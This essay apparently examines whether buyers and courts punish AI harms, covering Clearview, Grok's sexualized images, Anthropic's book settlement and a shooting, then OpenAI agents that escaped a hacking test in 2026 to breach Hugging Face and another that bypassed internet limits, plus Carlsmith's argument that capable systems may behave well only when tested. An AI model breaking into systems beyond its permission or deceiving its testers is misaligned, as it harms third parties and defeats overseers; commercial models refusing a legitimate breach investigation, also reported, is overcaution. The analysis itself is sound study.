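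Privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview AI in five European countries in May 2021. PPC Land lists fines of €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France in 2022 and €30.5 million from the Netherlands in 2024. Britain fined the company £7.5 million. Including penalties for delay, the total is usually given as about €100 million, more than six times the company's annual recurring revenue in early 2025.

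Clearview had not paid any of its EU fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists published by Solomon. The company has no offices or assets in the European Union, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect such fines. When the Greek consulate in New York tried to deliver the penalty notice, nobody came to receive it. A Greek official said, "We don't expect to get the payment." The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives in October 2025, and Reuters (2025) reported that the executives could face jail. Clearview is still fighting the British fine. It argues that its search engine does not monitor people's behavior and that an order to delete people's data could end its business.

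The regulators had more success with Clearview's potential customers. The Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organization using the service could expect a heavy fine of its own. Such a fine works like Pigou's tax, except that the buyer pays it. It gives a police force a reason to refuse the product even if the force doesn't care about the people in the database. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU.

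Americans had a stronger claim and collected little more. In a lawsuit in Illinois, whose biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, the two sides agreed to give the victims a 23 percent stake in Clearview. Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reports that the judge valued the stake at $51.75 million. A retired judge who mediated the case wrote that Clearview "did not have the funds to pay a multi-million-dollar judgment" (Fortune, 2024).

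The Clearview settlement gives victims a stake in the company, but they receive money only after certain events, such as a public sale of its shares. If 200 million Americans qualified, the stake would be worth about 26 cents per person before lawyers' fees. It will be worth more if Clearview sells more searches of their faces, so the victims now have a financial interest in the practice they sued over. Twenty-two state attorneys general opposed the settlement, partly because it did too little to prevent future harm, according to Smalley's *Clearview AI settles class-action privacy lawsuit worth an estimated $50 million*.

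Clearview's customers meanwhile bought more. Its departing chief executive said 2024 brought its highest revenue and greatest growth, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. The American immigration agency ICE later spent nearly $4 million on the service, according to 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition*. The main limits on its sales were legal. In 2022, to settle an earlier suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies access and to stop serving Illinois government agencies for five years.

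### Grok's sexualized images

Some users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, wanted to harm the people in the photos they had it alter, whereas Clearview's customers were indifferent to the people in its photos. xAI also owned the social network X, where from late December 2025 users could reply to a woman's photo and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or undress her. Grok posted the result publicly. Some of the photos showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

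xAI first responded, on January 9, 2026, by limiting image requests on X to paying subscribers. The restriction cut the number of images but also made the feature a benefit of paying. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation with a possible fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. On January 14 xAI said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters later found that it would still make sexualized images after being told that the person had not agreed, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recalls.

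Investors, app stores and subscribers put little visible pressure on xAI. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed available, though Apple and Google may have applied pressure in private. xAI announced $20 billion of new investment on January 6, in the middle of the scandal, and the next month SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. There is no public sign that many subscribers canceled, but xAI doesn't regularly publish subscriber numbers.

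UA.News' *Ofcom probes X over online safety laws* reports that after regulators' questions, the company, now named SpaceXAI, also barred British users of the separate Grok service from making or viewing pornographic content. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published in October 2026, said the regulator had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission had not decided either by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three yearly risk reports to the Commission had mentioned Grok. She cites internal documents that put the team responsible for preventing major harms at two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took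 effect in the week of December 3.

### The authors who were paid

Anthropic paid far more for copying books than anyone has yet paid for the Grok images. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was legal, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies. The company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that summer, and another judge gave it final approval in July 2026.

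American copyright law lets an author claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work without proving any lost sales. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered about 482,000 books, so a trial could have cost the company between $360 million and $72 billion. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* gives possible damages in the hundreds of billions, which would require a longer list of books than the final one. The company paid about $3,100 a book, roughly four times the legal minimum.

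Finding the victims was also easy. Anthropic's files showed which books it had downloaded, and *Judge approves Anthropic's record-breaking $1.5 billion settlement for AI copyright lawsuit* (Moon, 2026) describes a published list where authors could look up their books. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to AP (2026). Owners of books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time got nothing, although Anthropic had copied those books in the same way.

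Customers showed no sign of minding, and Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $5 billion in August 2025 to $14 billion the following February. But the legal threat had changed the company's conduct before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024 it began buying and scanning millions of printed books. The settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files, but its customers could keep using the same Claude.

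### A school shooting and the chat logs

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. Van Rootselaar had used ChatGPT, and the victims' only connection to it was that its maker might have foreseen the attack.

OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's claim that reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but managers decided that the case did not meet their threshold and closed the account. The province says Van Rootselaar then opened another. Sam Altman later apologized for not alerting the police.

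The province and the school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on September 21, 2026, for negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school, for which the federal and provincial governments have each promised $100 million. Survivors and others had already filed 37 suits in the United States. No payment from the suits had been reported by early December.

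The plaintiffs have to show that a call would have stopped the attack. The lawsuit alleges it could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. But the police had already visited the family over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. The chats are the best evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI gave them to the police but has refused to show them to the province. In the Tesla case, by contrast, an expert for the victims recovered crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find them.

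Customers' interests may conflict with those of third parties here. OpenAI said it had acted out of respect for the user's privacy, and people who tell a chatbot their troubles have reason to value their privacy. If OpenAI reported more users, most of the people it reported would probably be harmless, and some customers might leave for a rival that reported nobody. OpenAI did relax its rules for contacting the police within weeks of the shooting, after Canadian ministers summoned its staff to Ottawa and months before the province sued.

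### Why some victims collected

| Incident | Who bore the harm | Buyers' response | Legal penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | One pedestrian | None possible after the service stopped; GM later ended funding | $2.1 million in fines; reported $8–12 million settlement | 22 days to lost permits; 14 months to GM's exit |
| Tesla Autopilot crash, 2019 | One bystander killed, another injured | No traceable loss of sales | $243 million, disputed | Over six years from crash to verdict |
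| Clearview AI, exposed 2020 | People in its database | Revenue grew | About €100 million in European fines, none known to be paid; 23% stake for Americans | Two years to first fine; five to US settlement's approval |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | People in altered photos, including children | No visible loss; new investment | No fine from Ofcom or the EU by early December 2026 | Days to first investigations; still open |
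| Anthropic's pirated books, sued 2024 | Authors and publishers | Revenue grew | $1.5 billion | One year from lawsuit to agreement |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | Eight people killed, their families and the town | No visible loss | None by early December 2026 | Seven months to the province's suit; still open |

The pedestrian in San Francisco and the families in Florida had injuries serious enough for a lawyer to take each case on its own, and cameras or computers had recorded what the cars did. The authors' losses were much smaller, and few of them could have afforded to sue alone. They could collect because the law provided damages for each book and a list showed whose books Anthropic had taken, so one court could handle all the claims together. The judge awarded their lawyers $101 million, which explains why lawyers look for cases like this.

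A woman whose photo Grok altered is seriously injured, but her case is harder. A stranger typed the request, and X has said that users who ask for illegal images will face the consequences, which puts the blame on someone she may never identify. She may also not know that the image exists, and women in her position have no list like the authors' to check.

A clear legal right is worth little against a company that can't pay. Illinois has about 12.5 million residents. If a tenth of them had each won the minimum of $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1.25 billion, more than five times the $225 million at which the judge valued the whole company. Anthropic could pay the authors who sued it because investors had just valued it at $183 billion. With Anthropic's money, Clearview might have paid the people in its database in cash instead of giving them a stake in the company.

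Most of the money has gone toward this kind of claim. Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices* cites an estimate by the cybersecurity company Surfshark that seven large technology companies have faced about $3.5 billion in AI-related fines and settlements since 2022. If the count includes both Anthropic's settlement and the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 for scanning faces in photos without consent, those two make up more than four-fifths of the total. The Texas law, like the copyright law, sets penalties for each violation. Meta's payment went to the state, however, not to the people in the photos.

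Even wealthy companies with offices in Europe can delay payment for years. Ireland's privacy regulator oversees many of the American technology companies in Europe. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, less than half of 1 percent. A court must confirm the fines before they fall due.

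## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents escaped from a test of hacking ability at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little or no supervision. Nobody asked for the attack, whereas users asked Grok to alter women's photos and Clearview's staff chose to copy people's faces.

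*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports one plaintiff's claim that the agents wanted data that would raise their test scores. No AI failure since 2022 comes closer than this attack to the harm Carlsmith worries about. The agents acted against their developer's wishes, gained access to someone else's computers as a means to a goal, and hurt a company that had no part in the test. Still, nothing public suggests that they tried to gain lasting power over anyone. The agents were also part of an experiment, so no buyer could have prevented the attack by refusing to buy a product.

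### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 (Straight Arrow News, *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*). Co-founder Thomas Wolf said the company at first had no idea where the attack came from (Fakti.bg, *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*). On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. No employee had directed the agents, and for several days nobody at OpenAI knew what they had done (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). If OpenAI had not admitted this, buyers might never have learned whose agents carried out the attack.

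Hugging Face was better equipped than most victims. It used an AI model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, which helped it contain the breach. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, explains that it had to use GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and refused the job.

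OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software code, in May. In June, its models obtained nonpublic data from Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of both incidents only after the Hugging Face attack, so customers could not react earlier.

OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

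Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### What the victim asked for

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, did not sue OpenAI but asked it to publish complete records of its agents' actions and to provide $100 million in computing power for researchers and developers to build better cybersecurity tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July. The computing power was meant for the whole field, not as compensation for Hugging Face, and would have been worth less than a day of OpenAI's revenue that autumn.

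Delangue called the incident the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and wanted the industry to treat it as a shared problem. Some security researchers blamed ordinary human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated its test properly. If they are right, a negligence lawsuit would be the usual remedy. Delangue may have had practical reasons not to sue. Hugging Face had contained the breach, so its provable losses may have been small, and it hosts other developers' models, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them.

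The response from other technology companies is hard to classify. Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, formed an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and defensive tools. OpenAI was not a member, but neither were Anthropic and Google, and the alliance did little to cut OpenAI off from business. Nvidia and many of its partners had also just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download, and the attack gave them a new argument against a ban.

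### Whether customers left

OpenAI's customers were in a good position to punish it. The attack was widely reported, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and rival models were readily available. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, a letter from Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses, describes switching between models as increasingly easy and says customers have the stronger position in contract talks. Three of the four conditions for punishing a seller were met, but the fourth, that the buyers themselves bear the harm, was not.

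Ramp counts how many of its business clients pay each AI developer. Inc. Russia gives the figures for May, July and October.

| Share of Ramp's clients paying | May | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39% | Almost 40% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 41% | Almost 44% | 43.8% | 44.8% |

OpenAI gained clients after the attack. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed OpenAI's growth over the summer to the popularity among software developers of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models OpenAI was testing when the attack happened. Businesses bought a version with its safety restrictions switched on, so they could reasonably have thought it was safer than the one in the test.

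The sample leans toward technology companies and misses large corporations that pay through other providers. The number of clients is also a poor measure of spending, since about 1 percent of the companies account for 80 percent of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few of the biggest had left, the table would hardly change. But spending didn't fall either. In October, Ramp's clients spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's models than in September and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026).

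OpenAI's total revenue is harder to follow because the company is private and most of the figures come from unnamed sources. These figures are usually for annualized revenue, which is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Reports put annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. If both figures are right, annualized revenue grew by about 70 percent between mid-August and late September.

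The $70 billion figure was too high. OpenAI had told investors that its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Investors had tried to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that they started from $40 billion for August and added the 70 percent growth that OpenAI had then reported. The August figure had also been adjusted, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, so comparing $40 billion with $50 billion doesn't give the true growth either.

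OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports. Anthropic's revenue grew at about the same rate, to roughly $17 billion. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, slightly more than in the previous quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

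OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualized revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its own target, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources blamed this largely on the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, customers kept buying after an attack on another company but responded within weeks when a product disappointed them. The attack and the stall may still be connected, because OpenAI had shelved another model for safety reasons that autumn and may have had less to offer as a result.

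Investors stayed too, but at a lower valuation than OpenAI had hoped for. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion before the attack, and in November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that it had cut both the size of the funding round and its target valuation. OpenAI also put off going public until 2027. In September, Sam Altman had said that safety concerns made it a bad time to do so, according to Business Today. The delay is the clearest sign that these incidents affected OpenAI's access to investors, although OpenAI chose it.

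These figures rule out a sudden mass departure of customers, but they cannot show how much business OpenAI lost because of the attack. Economists cannot run an event study because OpenAI has no public share price. They also lack a comparison group, because OpenAI's closest rivals disclosed similar incidents within weeks, and all of them were releasing new models and cutting prices at the time. OpenAI might have grown faster without the attack. Four months is also a short time to judge, since a large customer with a yearly contract may not yet have had to decide whether to renew.

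### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI may have lost more through its own response to the attack than through its customers' reactions. It promised stronger controls on its agents, better-isolated test environments and more spending on safety. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

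OpenAI announced a second pause after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on September 20, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that let them operate other software. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

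On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October and was selling GPT-6.2 by early December.

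OpenAI had several reasons to act, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. Regulators had started asking questions, and AI executives were calling for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. California alleges that a swarm of the company's agents had broken into them and obtained administrator access to critical ones. Customers, too, would have cause to complain about a model that exceeded its authority on their computers, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been an ordinary case of holding back a faulty product.

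### The lawsuits

A coalition of state attorneys general reacted within weeks, demanding answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so it was not a response to the attack.

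Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, asked a court on September 28 to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further. Its original suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

The next day a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack itself. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, but no damages. It cites a California law that prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted alone. Because Hugging Face is not a party, LASST had to show that it was harmed itself, and it says it diverted staff and money to deal with the attack.

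*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's complaint about "OpenAI's insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". LASST was alluding to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organizations to make cyber defense a priority. When an organization such as a hospital buys better security because test agents might escape, that spending is an externality even if no agent ever attacks it, because OpenAI created the risk and OpenAI's prices don't reflect the cost. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

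California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument when he sued on November 16. He wrote that people who use computers connected to the internet should not be "forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. He calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community, and says the company misled people about its safeguards and refused to give investigators details of the 80 incidents. He wants a judge to order changes to its practices, take away any profits from the misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

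OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta had said in September that he was also examining Anthropic (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling in California's case, and OpenAI had paid no reported penalty over the attack.

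### What the penalty could come to

The size of a penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. California names two OpenAI entities as defendants, so each violation could cost $5,000 in total. The table compares the penalties under three ways of counting violations with annualized revenue of $50 billion. The 10 million users in the last row are an assumption, used to show the possible penalty if the court counted each Californian OpenAI misled as a violation.

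| What counts as a violation | Number | Penalty | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| Each action by the agents that Hugging Face reviewed | 17,000 | $85 million | 15 hours |
| Each California user misled about safety | 10 million | $50 billion | 1 year |

The penalty in the first row would be no deterrent. A penalty as large as the one in the last row is unlikely, because judges can reduce such totals, as Judge Mathew did with Meta's in New Mexico. Unlike Clearview, OpenAI could probably pay a large penalty, since it says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

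Making a developer give up its profits from unsafe testing may recover little money. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and a court would have to work out how much the company had gained by testing its agents with weak safeguards.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost the company far more than the smaller penalties. If OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and a court-ordered safety check delays by one month a model that would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the delay costs it about $417 million, roughly a thousand times the penalty for 80 violations.

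## Would buyers reject a power-seeking AI?

Nobody has knowingly put on sale an AI that seeks lasting power, so no sales figures or share prices can show how buyers would react to one. OpenAI's customers stayed after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but nothing public suggests that those agents were seeking lasting power. The available evidence consists of arguments, economic models and what AI company employees expect their employers to do.

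### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues in detail that companies could release such a system anyway. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they model the world well enough to predict how more money, more computers or a disabled off switch would affect their ability to achieve their goals.

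His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
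| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

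Two of the premises concern the market. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build AI that plans, mainly because planning is useful. A company that wants an AI to design a drug or run a sales campaign needs it to choose actions by their likely results. These incentives can exist even if nobody wants the danger. He compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Buyers would be just as happy with fire-resistant tables, but carpenters still have an incentive to make flammable ones.

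His main doubt about the incentives was that collections of narrow tools might do the same work without any system that plans. By 2026 companies were paying for agents such as Replit's and Claude Code, which plan and act with little supervision. This demand weakens his doubt, although today's agents may not meet his definition.

He was less sure that dangerous systems would be much easier to build than equally attractive safe ones. A system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually encounter, and its developers can restrict and monitor what it does.

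### Why a company might release one

Carlsmith's chapter on deployment begins by acknowledging that buyers tend to reject dangerous products. If engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, people would not fly, so there would not be constant crashes. A cleaning robot that killed its owners' cats would not sell. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing faced about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in canceled orders.

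He therefore expects few companies to deliberately release systems that misbehave openly. He worries about a system that performs so well in tests that buyers would lose a lot by turning it down. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which would design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. They would work well under the right incentives, but would take power if that got them more food. If a pandemic were spreading, or a rival were already using the chimpanzees, some people would use them despite knowing the risk.

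A company deciding whether to deploy an AI that might seek power weighs its own gains against its own losses. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters bear little of the damage their carbon does. Competition makes matters worse. A developer that would spend six more months on testing if its lead were secure may skip them when a rival is close behind, which gives the rival a reason to cut its own testing short. The chance that at least one company is careless also rises as more companies become able to build such systems.

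Carlsmith does not think a race to the bottom on AI safety is inevitable. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first but don't seem to have raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability keep standards up. The dispute is over how far market forces alone can keep them up.

### Testing the argument

Together with the cases of lead, oil and diesel, Carlsmith's chapter suggests an argument in three steps:

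1. Buyers punish harm that they bear and notice.
2. The harm from a power-seeking AI falls mostly on other people and comes late.
3. So buyers would not reliably keep such a system off the market.

The share-price studies of British financial companies and American polluters support the claim about buyers fairly well. Buyers sometimes punish companies for harming others, as they did at BP's stations in 2010, but only mildly.

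The claim about who is harmed, and when, is less secure. An agent that collects passwords would probably start with its owner's. The attack on Hugging Face hurt a third party, as the argument predicts, but the victim noticed within days. Carlsmith expects longer delays from more capable systems, because a system that can predict when it would be caught has reason to behave well until power-seeking is worth the risk. Closer monitoring could make this delay longer, unlike the delay with asbestos, which came from the biology of the disease and would have been the same however closely anyone watched.

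The conclusion includes the word "reliably" because some buyers would refuse. A bank or a defense ministry might test an agent for months and reject it. But a minority of buyers can make the agent profitable, so it would stay off the market only if nearly all buyers refused it.

### A release worth $50 billion

An invented example shows the size of the gap. A developer worth $1 trillion could add $50 billion to its value by releasing a new model. The model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe costing $400 trillion, or three to four years of world output. The catastrophe would wipe out the developer, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth.

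developer's expected loss = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

world's expected loss = 1% × $400 trillion = $4 trillion

The developer's net gain is $40 billion, so it releases the model. The world's expected loss is $4 trillion, 80 times the developer's gross gain of $50 billion. Customers would benefit too, but even if they gained ten times as much as the developer, their $500 billion would equal only an eighth of the loss.

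| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | World's expected loss | Does the developer gain by releasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $40 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $400 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $10 billion | $4 trillion | Yes |
| 5% | $50 billion | $20 trillion | Breaks even |
| 10% | $100 billion | $40 trillion | No |

If the developer's $50 billion were the only benefit, the release would be worth the risk to the world only with a chance of catastrophe below one in 8,000, compared with the developer's own limit of one in 20.

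A boycott would narrow the gap but not close it. If four-fifths of buyers refused the model and the gain shrank in proportion, the release would still be worth $10 billion to the developer, which would break even at a 1 percent risk. At a risk of half a percent, the developer would still release the model, and the world's expected loss would be $2 trillion.

### One person's share of an extinction

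Buyers face the same kind of calculation on a smaller scale. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. She believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that systems like it are gradually taking power away from humanity, which she cares about. But her own choice adds very little to the problem, so she won't pay an extra $9,900 for the human lawyer.

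Suppose her purchase raises the chance of the $400 trillion catastrophe by one in a billion. The expected cost to the world is $400,000, about 40 times what she saves. If the loss were divided equally among 8 billion people, her share would be $50,000, so her expected cost is 0.005 cents. If the catastrophe would also kill her and she values her life at $10 million, her expected cost rises to about one cent.

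AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to people who build the systems. In its example, an employee thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the largest model yet is the one that will threaten humanity. She values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as her career. Stopping the project is therefore worth less than a tenth of her career to her, and she would lose more than that by stopping it.

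If she also expects someone else to build the model, stopping achieves even less. In the $50 billion example, a rival's release might already create a 1 percent risk, and the developer's own release might raise the total only to 1.2 percent. The expected loss from the developer's decision would then be $2 billion instead of $10 billion.

This is also the best answer to the objection that a catastrophe would kill the company's customers, owners and their children along with everyone else. Carlsmith accepts that this personal danger is an important difference from climate change, where the damage to each emitter is small and delayed. But each decision may add little to the total risk, and people have often risked their lives for power, military victory or scientific discovery.

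The objection is strongest when the risk is large and the people in charge believe in it. A founder who owned 5 percent of the developer would gain a net $2 billion from the release but take on a 1 percent chance of dying. Many people would turn that down, especially if they were already rich. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the founder's added chance of dying is lower than an average 35-year-old American's chance of dying in an ordinary year, while the world's expected loss is still $400 billion. A founder who believes the risk is zero sees no personal danger to weigh against the gain.

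### Whether it would fail its customers first

A more practical objection is that an agent willing to take power from humanity could not be trusted with a customer's files either. Customers would catch it stealing money or ignoring instructions long before it could do anything worse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault of this kind.

The objection works for crude systems but less well for capable ones, because a capable system can serve a customer well while seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Bob does good work because his client pays him for it and keeps him away from the company's bank account. His work is no evidence of what he would do with access to the account. Customers often give agents more access as they come to trust them, but that trust is based on work the agents did with limited access.

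Testing can even favor the wrong systems. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who simulated the evolution of digital organisms and wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. After each mutation, his program measured how fast the organism multiplied in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped multiplying in the test environment and started again outside it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, the organisms evolved to multiply quickly only some of the time, so some still passed.

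In Ofria's program, organisms that grew fast during the test were deleted and any that grew fast only elsewhere survived, though none of them had a plan. Buyers who reject every agent they catch misbehaving could have the same effect on the market. The remaining agents would include honest ones and ones that behave differently when nobody is checking, and customers would have trouble telling them apart. The second *International AI Safety Report* warns that professional testers already face this problem.

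### Whether early incidents would change buyers' minds

Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave in ways that people catch. Carlsmith calls such cases "warning shots" and thinks they should alarm everyone. They might make the danger of power-seeking AI widely known, as Selikoff's studies of insulation workers did for asbestos, but much sooner.

But he gives reasons not to rely on them. Developers may correct the behavior without correcting its cause. For example, training that penalizes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that its trainers can detect. More capable systems may cause fewer incidents because they can better predict what will be detected, and this would look like progress on safety. Companies may also know about a problem and carry on. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at high levels from the late 1960s,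 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions continued to rise.

The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot by most of Carlsmith's criteria, and nearly everyone except buyers responded to it. If incidents make AI safer, they will probably do so through regulators, courts and developers.

### What insiders asked for

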